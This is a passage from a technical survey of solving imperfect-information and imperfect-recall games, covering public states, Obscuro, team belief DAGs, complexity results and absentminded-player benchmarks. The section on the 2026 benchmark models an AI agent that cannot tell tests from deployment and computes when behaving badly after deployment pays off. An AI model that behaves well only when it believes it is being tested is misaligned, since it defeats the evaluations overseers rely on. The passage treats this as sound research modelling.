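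An earlier reconstruction by Burch and colleagues gives odd results even in poker. It groups two nodes where a player is not acting into the same set whenever her sequences at both are equal, regardless of how many moves came before each. In Kuhn poker, player 2's sequence is empty both before the deal and while player 1 makes her opening move, so the start of the game and the completed deal become one public state.

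Kovařík and colleagues applied this reconstruction to limit Texas hold'em, following a line of play in which both players make only the default bets. One would expect 12 public states, since there are four rounds, each with a deal and a move by each player. But player 1's sequence doesn't change between her moves, which puts player 2's move and the next deal in one set. Player 2's sequence likewise joins each deal to player 1's next move. Merging the overlapping sets leaves five public states:

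| Public state | Who moves at its nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dealer, player 1 |
| 2 | Player 2, dealer, player 1 |
| 3 | Player 2, dealer, player 1 |
| 4 | Player 2, dealer, player 1 |
| 5 | Player 2 |

These don't match the betting rounds. Counting moves would separate the 12 stages, but it would still treat the *flop*, the three cards that the dealer turns face up after the first round, incorrectly. Player 2 would learn them only at his own turn, so all 22,100 possible flops would share one public state while player 1 decided.

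Poker programs avoided the problem because their programmers wrote into the code which cards are dealt face up. Kovařík and colleagues point out that such methods are hard to transfer to other games.

### Search when little is public

Even a correct list of public states is useful only if each one is small enough. In two-player Texas hold'em, a public state contains at most about 1.6 million combinations of private cards. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Game Representations*, study a version of CFR that visits public states instead of individual histories. This version is never slower than plain CFR and is much faster in poker, but they expect both to be similarly slow in games such as blind chess, where little is public. They suggest that CFR's impressive published results may be skewed because researchers have tested it mostly on games like poker.

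Listing the histories in a public state can also be hard. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which player 1 secretly sets a number of switches on or off. After each later move, everyone sees a random true statement about three of the switches, such as "switch 2 is on or switch 5 is off or switch 7 is on". Finding even one history that fits the public observations requires finding settings that satisfy all the statements, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

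*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) proposed searching without public states. In one example, chance draws a number n from 1 to N. Player 1 learns n/2 and player 2 learns (n + 1)/2, both rounded down, then they play a version of matching pennies whose payoffs depend on n. If player 1 sees a 2, she knows that n is 4 or 5. Player 2 might therefore consider any number from 3 to 6 possible, and he might think that she considers any number from 2 to 7 possible. Repeating this reasoning eventually includes all N numbers, so nothing about n is common knowledge. The game has perfect recall and can have equal depths, but dividing it by public information does not separate any values of n.

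Their method limits how far the solver follows this chain. Let I be the player's information set, and let I² contain every node that at least one player cannot distinguish from some node in I. In the example, I contains the numbers 4 and 5, and I² contains 3 to 6. The solver keeps only the nodes in I² and their descendants, and it changes the player's strategy only at I and below.

Solving only for the case a player observes, with her strategy for the other cases fixed, can make her overall strategy worse. Suppose chance draws a number from 1 to 100 and shows it only to player 1. The players then choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins if they match. Player 1's prepared strategy is to choose heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, which player 2 can exploit slightly by always choosing heads. If player 1 sees the number 17 and keeps her strategy for the other 99 numbers fixed, switching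 to tails for 17 brings her overall mixture closer to even. But she reasons the same way whatever number she sees, so she always chooses tails, and an opponent who also always chooses tails beats her every time.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that the prepared strategy never becomes more exploitable if the player makes each change permanent and uses it only in later games. In the example, she would switch to tails for about four numbers before her overall mixture was even, after which she would have nothing left to correct. But she has to store every change.

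Their later program, Obscuro, plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, show that a common-knowledge set in this game can contain more than 10¹⁸ positions. They give an example of two positions that seem unrelated but are connected by a chain of nine information sets. Each position is reached after two moves by both sides.

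Obscuro keeps a list of all positions consistent with what it has seen, which contains about 17,000 positions on average. Before each move, it takes its search tree from the previous move and adds a random sample of these positions if the tree contains too few. It then extends the tree while solving it with a variant of CFR, and uses the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the leaves. Unlike the 2021 method, it also recalculates its own strategy in the rest of I², as if nothing outside I² mattered. In the example with the hidden number, it would choose its play for all 100 numbers together.

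| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's result |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 834 wins, 33 draws, 133 losses |
| Human players of varying strength | 100 | 97 wins, 3 losses |
| Top-ranked human player | 20 | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| Obscuro without recalculation in the rest of I² | 1,000 | 532 wins, 96 draws, 372 losses |

It ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor for the matches against humans. Zhang and Sandholm define their games as two-player, zero-sum and timeable, with an observation for each player at every node. So the method doesn't need public states, but it still assumes a common clock and players who remember their observations. It also has no safety guarantee, and the match results don't establish an upper limit on how much a perfect opponent could win against it.

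Obscuro relies on listing all possible positions and on an engine built for ordinary chess. For more complex games, Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning the evaluation function and sampling positions according to a model of the opponent's behavior. They cite a 2022 Stratego program that learned to play well without any search during play, and say such programs lack search largely because subgame solvers didn't scale beyond poker.

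## Computing solutions when players forget

Linear programs, CFR and most subgame solvers rely on players remembering what they did. For a player who forgets, we can start from her expected payoff, which is a polynomial in her action probabilities.

Give each action a variable, the probability that the player takes it. The probability that she makes all her moves on the path to a leaf z is then a product of variables, which Gimbert and colleagues call the *leaf monomial* μ(z). In a one-player game, her expected payoff is the *payoff polynomial*

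U = Σ p(z) · u(z) · μ(z), summed over all leaves z,

where p(z) is the probability of the chance moves on the path and u(z) is the payoff. The variables can't be negative, and they must add up to 1 at each information set.

Take the earlier die game, in which the partners Alice and Bob count as one forgetful player. They win 1 if their picks of heads or tails match and the die shows 0 or 2, or if their picks differ and it shows 1. Suppose that neither observes anything, and that Alice picks heads with probability a and Bob with probability b. Then

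U = 2/3 · [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] + 1/3 · [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = 2/3 − a/3 − b/3 + 2ab/3.

The probability of winning is linear in a for fixed b and linear in b for fixed a, so some pure strategy is optimal. They win with probability 2/3 if both always pick the same side and 1/3 if they always pick different sides.

Now let Alice see whether the die shows 2, and let a₂ be the probability that she picks heads when it does. Neither partner can tell 0 from 1, and if Alice and Bob don't know which of these came up, any pair of picks wins for exactly one of them. The payoff polynomial is

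U = 1/3 + 1/3 · [a₂b + (1 − a₂)(1 − b)],

and its maximum is still 2/3. Letting Bob see Alice's pick doesn't help either, for the same reason.

If a player isn't absentminded, each monomial contains at most one variable from each information set. Absentmindedness can produce higher powers, as in the driver's payoff 4p − 3p².

We can also go from polynomials to games. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) establishes a one-to-one correspondence between the two. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, with each variable between 0 and 1. A chance move picks one of the two terms with probability 1/2. For the first term, the player passes through information set x twice and y once, and earns 4 if she goes left every time. For the second,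 she passes through x, y and z once each, and loses 6 if she goes left every time. All other leaves pay 0. She does best by going left at x and y and right at z, which earns her 2 on average. Maximizing arbitrary polynomials of this kind is NP-hard, so finding the best strategy in such games is NP-hard too.

### How hard the problem is

The table below shows how hard it is to compute the most that player 1 can guarantee, either alone or against an opponent in a zero-sum game. Two entries, Δ₂ᵖ and Σ₂ᵖ, are complexity classes beyond NP. A program could solve any problem in Δ₂ᵖ in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP problems. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a certain condition holds?", where the condition is easy to check.

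| Player 1 | Player 2 | Mixed strategies | Behavior strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-loss recall | None | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| No absentmindedness | None | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Absentminded | None | — | NP-complete |
| Perfect recall | A-loss recall | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| A-loss recall | Perfect recall | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| No absentmindedness | Perfect recall | NP-complete | NP-complete |
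| No absentmindedness | No absentmindedness | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that the problem is NP-complete for one player without absentmindedness. Carminati and colleagues proved the results in the last row for games where all nodes of an information set are at the same depth. Their hardness results hold even without chance moves and with a fixed number of members on each team.

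The completeness results for behavior strategies allow a small error because the best probabilities may be irrational. Finding an exact answer can be harder. Gimbert and colleagues showed in 2020 that, even with A-loss recall, it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is less than a given number.

The Σ₂ᵖ result matches the form of the question, which is whether player 1 has a strategy that earns at least v against every plan of player 2. If player 2 has perfect recall, a program can quickly find his best plan, so the problem is in NP.

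Player 1 has more options with mixed strategies, but searching them is no harder and probably easier. Mixed strategies form a convex set, so a program can use the *ellipsoid method*, which repeatedly cuts away regions that can't contain a solution. Finding each cut means solving a problem that an NP oracle can handle, such as finding a forgetful opponent's best plan.

### A logical formula as a game

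The one-player problem is hard because a game can encode *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Carminati and colleagues give a version of a reduction by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern that turns the list into a game for two partners:

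1. Chance picks a clause at random, and then one of its three variables.
2. Partner 1 sees the variable but not the clause, and calls the variable true or false.
3. Partner 2 sees the clause, but neither the chosen variable nor partner 1's answer. He names one of the clause's variables.
4. The partners win 1 if he names the chosen variable and partner 1's answer makes the clause true.

A pure strategy for partner 1 assigns true or false to every variable. Partner 2 names the chosen variable with probability 1/3, whatever he does. His best choice is a variable that makes the clause true under partner 1's assignment, if there is one. The partners therefore win with probability 1/3 times the share of clauses that the assignment makes true.

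For example, take the eight clauses we get from "x or y or z" by negating the variables in every possible way. Every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so the partners can win with probability at most 7/24. In general, the partners can reach 1/3 only if some assignment makes every clause true. The tree has just 18 leaves per clause, so a fast algorithm for such games would solve 3-SAT quickly. Even computing the value to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard.

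If we treat the partners as one player, she sees a variable, answers, and then forgets both the variable and her answer. The game doesn't have A-loss recall because she forgets more than her own action.

### Splitting and reordering

A player with A-loss recall can work out a forgotten action from her own plan. An algorithm can use this by splitting an information set whenever no pure strategy can reach both parts. This step, called *inflation*, doesn't change any pure strategy's payoff. Carminati and colleagues note that it turns games with A-loss recall into games with perfect recall, which we can solve in polynomial time.

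In the die game where neither partner observes anything, we split Bob's information set according to Alice's pick. If Alice picks heads, Bob wins with probability 2/3 by picking heads and 1/3 by picking tails. If she picks tails, these probabilities are swapped, so the value is 2/3.

Against an opponent, splitting finds the best mixed strategy but not always the best behavior strategy. In the penalty kick, the shooter can reproduce the split game's solution by randomly choosing a complete plan before play, but not by randomizing separately at each decision. That is why, when a player with A-loss recall faces an opponent with perfect recall, finding the player's best mixed strategy takes polynomial time, while finding the best behavior strategy is NP-hard.

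In 2025, Gimbert and colleagues extended the method to games that have A-loss recall only after we reorder the player's moves. If Alice sees whether the die shows 2, the game doesn't have A-loss recall. But it does if Bob picks before Alice, because by Alice's turn the combined player has forgotten only Bob's pick. Reordering the picks doesn't change the leaf monomials, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the payoff polynomial stays the same too.

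To find such an order, the algorithm lists the player's own actions on the path to each leaf.

1. Connect two lists if they contain actions from the same information set, and handle each connected group separately.
2. In each group, look for an information set that has an action in every list. If there is none, no reordering works.
3. Put that information set first. For each of its actions, collect the lists that contain the action, delete it from them, and repeat the procedure with what remains.

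If several information sets qualify in step 2, the choice among them doesn't affect whether the algorithm succeeds. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the tree. In the example, every list contains an action of Bob's. Deleting Bob's actions leaves two separate groups, one for each of Alice's information sets, and the algorithm is done.

This test doesn't use the time of a move. The volunteer who fills in questionnaires A and B in random order can't remember, while filling in one, whether she has done the other. Her game has neither A-loss recall nor an exact timing. But every list contains an answer to A and an answer to B, so we can put A first and solve the game.

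Reordering fails if Bob also sees Alice's pick. He then has one information set for heads and another for tails, and no information set appears in every list. Gimbert and colleagues get around this by adding decisions. Before Alice moves, Bob now chooses both how he would respond to heads and how he would respond to tails. Let a be the probability that Alice picks heads in one of her information sets, and let c and d be the probabilities that Bob picks heads after her heads and her tails. Then

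ac = acd + ac(1 − d),

so one leaf of the old game corresponds to two leaves of the new one. If we count 0 and 1 as a single outcome of the die, the tree grows from 8 leaves to 16.

The same method works in every game without absentmindedness. In the extreme case, the player makes a decision for every information set in a fixed order, and so writes down a complete plan. The tree can then become exponentially larger, and sometimes this is unavoidable. Gimbert and colleagues describe games with on the order of n² leaves for which every equivalent A-loss game of this kind has at least on the order of 2ⁿ leaves. But the method takes only polynomial time if the number of rounds of added decisions has a fixed limit.

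### Teams as forgetful players

Much of the work on forgetful players concerns teams. Carminati and colleagues combine a team's members into one player who has all their information sets. Conversely, they turn a forgetful player into a team by giving each information set to a separate member and dividing the payoff among the members. If the player isn't absentminded, each member moves at most once and so has perfect recall.

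A behavior strategy then describes a team whose members randomize independently, while a mixed strategy describes a team whose members together pick a plan at random before the game.

The difference matters in their signalling game. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to partner 1, who publicly announces "0" or "1". Partner 2 and an opponent then each guess the bit. The team wins 1 if partner 2 is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

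Suppose the partners randomize independently. After a given announcement, let q be the probability that the bit is 1 and r the probability that partner 2 guesses 1. The team wins with probability qr if the opponent guesses 0, and (1 − q)(1 − r) if the opponent guesses 1. Their product is q(1 − q) · r(1 − r), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller probability is at most 1/4. The opponent can therefore limit the team's payoff to 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The partners can guarantee this payoff by having partner 2 guess at random after an uninformative announcement.

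If the partners can toss a coin together before the game, they can raise the team's payoff to 0. On heads, partner 1 announces the true bit and partner 2 repeats it. On tails, partner 1 announces the wrong bit and partner 2 reverses it. Partner 2 is always right, while the opponent, who doesn't know how the coin fell, learns nothing from the announcement. The team can't do better, because the opponent can always be right half the time by guessing at random.

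### From forgetting to beliefs

To find such correlated strategies, Carminati and colleagues convert the team's game into one with perfect recall. They imagine a coordinator who plays for the whole team but sees only information that the team will never forget. She deals with everything else by giving instructions for every case. The construction has four parts:

- **Connectivity graph.** Join two nodes at the same depth if the team has an information set that contains each of them or a node below it. The team can't tell such nodes apart, or may later be unable to.
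- **Beliefs.** The coordinator has a set of candidates for the current node. The graph may divide them into several connected pieces. She learns which piece contains the true node, and this piece is her belief.
- **Prescriptions.** She picks one action for every information set that overlaps her belief, and the player whose turn it is follows the instruction for his or her own information set.
- **Update.** At the team's nodes, she keeps only the moves she prescribed. At all other nodes she keeps every possible move. The remaining nodes are her new candidates.

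In the signalling game, partner 1 can distinguish the two bits, but partner 2 can't tell them apart later if partner 1 makes the same announcement for both. The graph therefore joins the two nodes, and the coordinator's first belief contains both. She has four prescriptions: announce the truth, announce the opposite, always announce "0", or always announce "1".

If the coordinator prescribes the truth, her candidates after the announcement are "bit 0, announced 0" and "bit 1, announced 1". Partner 2 can tell these apart, so they are separate beliefs, and the coordinator can prescribe the correct guess for each. If she prescribes "always 0", both candidates are in one information set, so she has to choose one guess for both. She does best by prescribing the truth and its opposite half the time each.

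The *belief game* gives the coordinator a separate information set for each list of her past beliefs and prescriptions, so she has perfect recall. Carminati and colleagues prove that the belief game's pure strategies correspond one-to-one to those of the original game and earn the same payoffs. We can therefore solve the belief game with the sequence form or CFR. A team needs no coordinator during play, because the members can draw one of her pure strategies before the game and each work out the instructions alone.

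### The team belief DAG

The belief game can be enormous. If the original game has depth d and at most b actions at each node, its size can reach

b^(d(2k + 1)).

The *information complexity* k measures how much a team can forget. One information set *remembers* an earlier one if every path to it passes through the earlier one and takes the same action there. At each node, we collect the team's information sets so far that no later one remembers. Then k is the largest number of different information sets collected this way across the nodes of a single public state, which is a connected piece of the whole graph. It is 1 if all members always have the same information. In the signalling game it is 3, because partner 2's information set after an announcement doesn't remember either of partner 1's two.

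Much of the belief game's size comes from duplication. The possible continuations depend on the coordinator's current belief, not on how she reached it, so Carminati and colleagues merge all her decision points with the same belief. The result is the *team belief DAG*, a directed acyclic graph in which several paths can lead to the same point but no path returns to an earlier one.

The flow equations of the sequence form now allow several parents:

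Σ x(parents of s) = Σ x(s, prescription), for every decision point s.

The sequence form failed in the penalty kick because one information set had two parents, and the shooter's best choice there depended on her first choice, which she had forgotten. Merging beliefs does not cause this problem, because every path to a belief has the same possible continuations and payoffs. CFR on the DAG produces the same strategies as CFR on the belief game but takes less work per round.

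The DAG has at most

N · (b + 1)^(k + 1)

edges for each player, where N is the number of nodes in the original game. At each of the k information sets, either the team's strategy never arrives there or it takes one of b actions. These k facts determine which nodes of the public state the strategy can reach and what the coordinator prescribes there. For games with A-loss recall, the DAG has polynomial size.

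The bound depends exponentially on k, which is unavoidable under standard complexity assumptions. Carminati and colleagues mention four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two, where each player has 1,326 possible hands and k is at most 2,652. That is far smaller than the number of histories, but even with only two actions per decision the bound exceeds 10¹²⁶⁵, so it gives no reason to expect that the full game can be solved this way.

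Dividing the candidates by what the coordinator has prescribed also works better than dividing them by public states. In a family of games built to show the difference, a game with 16 chance outcomes needs about 1,000 edges when divided by beliefs and 30 million when divided by public states.

### Where the construction needs equal depths

Carminati and colleagues assume that all nodes of an information set lie at the same depth. The connectivity graph joins only nodes at the same depth, and the coordinator moves all her candidates forward one step at a time.

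The coin game, where player 1's only information set has nodes at two depths, shows why this assumption is needed. In the belief game, a coordinator playing for her could give one prescription for this information set after the first move and another after the second, so her action could depend on how many moves had been made, which she can't observe in the coin game. The coordinator could prescribe "first" and then "second", and player 1 would win every time instead of half the time.

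If a game has an exact timing, we can add pauses until the depths are equal. For other games, Carminati and colleagues consider the problem open and think a solution would require a new measure of information complexity that doesn't depend on time.

### Experiments with teams

Carminati and colleagues tested the DAG with a fast version of CFR on standard team games. They compared it with *column generation*, which starts with a few complete plans for each team and repeatedly adds best replies found by integer programming. In the games below, two players form a team against a third. The times show how long each method took to reach an accuracy of 0.0001, including the time to build the DAG.

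| Game | Nodes | k | Edges in the team's DAG | CFR on the DAG | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 15,564,765 | 98 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | — | Out of memory | 1.4 seconds |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 bet | 12,688 | 6 | 49,005 | 0.5 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Leduc, 5 ranks, 1 bet | 98,606 | 10 | 3,486,091 | 21 seconds | 28 minutes |
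| Leduc, 2 ranks, 5 bets | 1,299,005 | 4 | 4,183,685 | 43 seconds | Over 6 hours |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 13,749,608 | 2.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |

The information complexity k mattered more than the size of the tree. Kuhn poker with twelve ranks has only 33,001 nodes, but its k is 24, and its DAG didn't fit in 60 gigabytes of memory. The Leduc game with five bets has about 40 times as many nodes but took less than a minute. The belief game for Kuhn poker with eight ranks has 618 million nodes, about 40 times the number of edges in its DAG.

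The DAG also works for two teams. It took about 32 seconds on four-player liar's dice with three-sided dice and two players on each side. The column-generation program handled only three-player games.

### Absentminded players

No timeable game contains absentmindedness, so the belief construction doesn't apply to the absentminded driver or similar problems. Their payoff polynomials can have any degree, and the best strategy may have to randomize. Even approximating the best strategy to within a fixed error is NP-hard.

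One approach is to prove an upper bound on the payoff with *sums of squares*. For the driver,

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no strategy earns more than 4/3. For any fixed limit on the degree of the squares, a computer can search for such a proof in polynomial time. Higher limits allow stronger proofs but take longer. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) uses this approach to solve games with imperfect recall. Leon and colleagues use it to certify that players' payoffs are concave, which guarantees an equilibrium. Checking concavity directly is NP-hard once a payoff has degree three or more in a player's own strategy.

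Tewolde and colleagues settle for a causal equilibrium, in which the player can't gain by changing her action on a single visit to an information set. The value of such a change is a partial derivative of the payoff polynomial. If the driver drives on with probability c and exits with probability e, his payoff is U = 4ce + c². The derivatives are

4e + 2c for driving on and 4c for exiting.

At c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both equal 8/3, so he has no reason to change. He visits 5/3 exits on average, and dividing 8/3 by 5/3 gives 8/5, which matches the value of both actions at an exit in the earlier calculation by Aumann and colleagues.

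A causal equilibrium is a point where no small change in strategy improves the payoff to first order, so standard optimization methods can look for one. Tewolde and colleagues compared several of them:

- **Gradient descent** moves the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, then adjusts them so that they still add up to 1. The comparison also included an "optimistic" variant and AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes.
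- **Regret matching**, the rule that CFR uses at each information set, here treats the derivatives as the values of the actions. One variant, RM⁺, resets negative totals to zero after every round. Two "predictive" variants also use the latest derivatives to anticipate the next ones.
- **Gurobi**, a commercial solver, looks for the best strategy overall and tries to prove that nothing better exists.

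In the first six rounds of RM⁺, the driver drives on with probabilities 0.5, 1, 0.2, 0.656, 0.664 and 0.666. In zero-sum games, the guarantee for regret matching applies to the average strategy, but here the researchers used the strategy from the last round.

The derivatives in this method use the actual probability of every visit to a decision. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead weights a decision as if the player had been trying to reach it, and for an absentminded player it is unclear whether that means reaching it once or several times.

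### The 2026 benchmark

Tewolde and colleagues tested these methods on 61 problems of three kinds. In the *simulation problems*, an AI agent undergoes tests before deployment and can't tell a test from the real thing. In one example, the agent earns 10 for bad behavior after deployment and 1 for good behavior, but gets nothing if it behaves badly in a test. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second one with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

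(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25) · (10 − 9g).

The best choice is g ≈ 0.55, which earns about 2.43. But always behaving badly, which earns 2, is also a causal equilibrium. By taking a single good action, the agent would lose 9 if it is already deployed (probability 1/5) and gain 10 only if this is the first test and no second one follows (probability 4/25). The expected loss of 1.8 exceeds the expected gain of 1.6. A method that searches for causal equilibria can therefore stop at a strategy that isn't the best.

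In the *detection problems*, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as possible blood donors. It remembers the suitable candidates it has found but, to protect privacy, forgets having checked the others. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to playing Battleship without remembering your misses. The third kind consists of randomly generated trees.

Each method except Gurobi ran from 12 random starting points, and the reported results are medians. Most runs had a four-hour limit. Gurobi counted as converged if it finished, and the other methods if they came within 10⁻⁶ of satisfying the conditions for a causal equilibrium.

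| Method | Converged | Found the best value of any method | Average rank for convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.84 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| RM⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% | 4.24 |
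| Predictive RM⁺ | 80.3% | 70.5% | 3.99 |

Regret matching clearly beat plain gradient descent. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, RM⁺ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45, and both reached the same value. Regret matching's lead over AMSGrad is less clear, because AMSGrad converged on more problems and was more often the fastest. But the researchers tried 27 settings of AMSGrad on each problem and reported the best, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune.

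AMSGrad was fast but sometimes converged to a worse value. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, it converged in 23 minutes to a value of 15.87, while RM⁺ took over three hours and reached 16.36.

Gurobi failed to finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. Among the problems reported in detail, the other methods also found the optimal value whenever Gurobi finished. But on a random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a strategy worth 0.69 when its time ran out, while none of the other methods got above 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching end up arbitrarily far below the best payoff.

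## Which games fail the two conditions

Most familiar card and board games have perfect recall and an exact timing. Games usually lack one or both because someone has treated partners as one player, hidden the order of moves, or made a program discard earlier information. The table gives one information set from each of six games.

| Game | Nodes in one information set | Perfect recall | Exact timing | Equal depths |
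|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hold'em | Opponent holds different cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | Opponent needed one attempt or two | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bridge, with partners as one player | Partner holds different cards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a hidden order | Moving first, or second after the other player cooperated | Yes | No | No |
| Die-roll poker, remembering only the sum | Rolled 1 then 5, or 5 then 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
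| Agent that can't tell a test from deployment | In a test, or deployed after passing one | No | No | No |

### Card games, hidden attempts and partners

In two-player Texas hold'em, suppose a player holds two queens, the dealer has turned over the first three shared cards, and her opponent has checked. She can't see 47 of the 52 cards, so her information set contains a node for each of the 47 · 46 / 2 = 1,081 hands her opponent might hold. Her own cards and bets are the same at all these nodes, as perfect recall requires. Both players also see when a deal or bet happens, so all the nodes lie at the same depth. Jakobsen and colleagues mention hold'em as a game that one can time by allowing one action per time unit.

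In phantom tic-tac-toe, neither player sees the other's marks, so a player may secretly try several squares before finding a free one. Suppose X starts in the center. O may immediately mark one of the other eight squares, or first try the center, fail, and then mark one of the eight. When X moves again, her information set contains eight nodes after two moves and eight after three. X's sequence is the same at all 16 nodes, so the game has perfect recall, but the nodes are at different depths.

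The game still has an exact timing if the referee reserves enough time for every turn. A player whose opponent holds j squares can fail at most j times, provided she never tries a square she knows to be taken. She therefore needs at most j + 1 slots:

| Turn | Player | Squares the opponent holds | Reserved times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | O | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | X | 1 | 3–4 |
| 4 | O | 2 | 5–7 |
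| 5 | X | 2 | 8–10 |
| 6 | O | 3 | 11–14 |
| 7 | X | 3 | 15–18 |
| 8 | O | 4 | 19–23 |
| 9 | X | 4 | 24–28 |

X always starts her second turn at time 3, whether O needed one attempt or two. If a failed attempt ended the turn, the players would alternate attempts and the depths would be equal without pauses.

Kriegspiel is chess in which the players can't see each other's pieces and a referee rejects illegal moves. In versions where only the player who attempted the move hears the rejection, the same method works. Each attempt consists of a starting square and a target square, so 64 · 63 = 4,032 slots per turn are enough if nobody repeats an attempt. At one second per slot, each turn would take about 67 minutes. If players could repeat rejected attempts without limit, no number of slots would be enough. This is the less serious kind of failure that Kovařík and colleagues illustrated with the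 cookie eater.

Bridge fails perfect recall if we treat partners as one player. Suppose North opens the bidding with one heart, East passes, and South has to bid. South knows only his own 13 cards, so North may hold any of about 8.1 billion hands, and the rules allow her to open one heart with any of them. The combined player knew North's hand when opening but has forgotten it by South's turn. Bridge is still timeable, because all players hear every bid and see every card played.

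### A prisoner's dilemma with a hidden order

Hiding the order of moves can produce a game with perfect recall and no exact timing. In economics, such games help explain cooperation. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (Nishihara, 1997) showed that players can cooperate in an equilibrium if they move one after another and don't know the order.

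In the simplest version, a fair coin decides which of two players moves first. On her turn, each player learns whether the other has already defected, and nothing else. An example in Doval and Ely's *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* (2020) has these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 5, 5 | −10, 10 |
| Player 1 defects | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

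If the players knew the order, the second would defect whatever the first had done. The first would foresee this and defect too, so both would earn 0.

Now suppose the order is hidden and both players plan to cooperate unless they hear of a defection. A player who hears of none is equally likely to be first or second. Cooperating earns her 5. If she defects, she earns 10 when she is second, but when she is first, the other player hears of it and defects too, and she earns 0. Defecting earns her 5 on average, the same as cooperating, so she has no reason to change her plan.

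With these payoffs, the equilibrium requires an exactly fair coin. If player 1 moves first with probability p, defecting costs her 5 when she is first and gains her 5 when she is second, so she cooperates only if

5p ≥ 5(1 − p).

Player 2 needs the opposite inequality, and both hold only at p = 1/2. If defecting against a cooperator yields 8 instead of 10, cooperation works for any p between 3/8 and 5/8.

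For the cycle test, let N₁ and N₂ be the information sets in which players 1 and 2 have heard of no defection, and D₁ and D₂ those in which they have heard of one. The merged graph has these arrows:

- from the coin toss to N₁ and N₂,
- from N₁ to N₂, and from N₂ to N₁, when the first player cooperates,
- from N₁ to D₂, and from N₂ to D₁, when the first player defects.

The arrows between N₁ and N₂ form a cycle, so the game has no exact timing. It has perfect recall because each player moves only once.

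### Not knowing one's place in a line

Nishihara's result requires someone to warn all the remaining players as soon as anyone defects. *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) drops this requirement. In its main example, wealthy people decide one after another whether to give to a community project. They don't know their places in the line, but each sees what the m people just before her did.

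Each of the n players either contributes 1 or keeps it. The project multiplies the total by r, with 1 < r < n, and divides the result equally among everyone. A contribution returns only r/n to the person who made it, so a player gains by contributing only if it persuades others to contribute.

Suppose that everyone contributes unless she sees a defection. A player who sees m contributions knows that she isn't among the first m, but she could be in any later place. If she contributes, so will everyone after her, and she earns r − 1. If she keeps her money, nobody after her contributes, and she earns r/n for every person before her. She expects (n + m − 1)/2 such people, so she contributes if

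r − 1 ≥ (r/n) · (n + m − 1)/2.

Solving for r gives

r ≥ 2 · (1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)).

For ten players who each see two predecessors, the threshold for r is about 2.22. With r = 2.5, contributing earns a player 1.5 and keeping the money earns her 1.375 on average. If players knew their positions, the last would keep her money and earn 2.25, and the eighth and ninth would also rather keep theirs. Earlier players would anticipate this, so cooperation would unravel. Cooperation survives because a player who sees two contributions cannot tell whether she is third, last or somewhere in between.

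Seeing more predecessors makes cooperation harder, because it lets a player rule out more of the early places. If each of the ten players saw five predecessors, the threshold would be 3.33. Gallice and Monzón prove that nobody contributes in any equilibrium below the threshold.

The threat to stop contributing must also be credible. If players see at least two predecessors, someone who sees a defection expects the next player to see one too, so contributing won't restore cooperation. If players see only one predecessor, a single contribution hides the earlier defection from all later players. When r is large, a player would then rather contribute than carry out the threat. Gallice and Monzón solve this by letting players forgive a defection with a certain probability, which makes them indifferent between contributing and defecting.

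This game also fails the cycle test. With ten players who each see two predecessors, any two players may be third and fourth, in either order, and each may have seen two contributions. So each player's information set comes before the other's in some plays.

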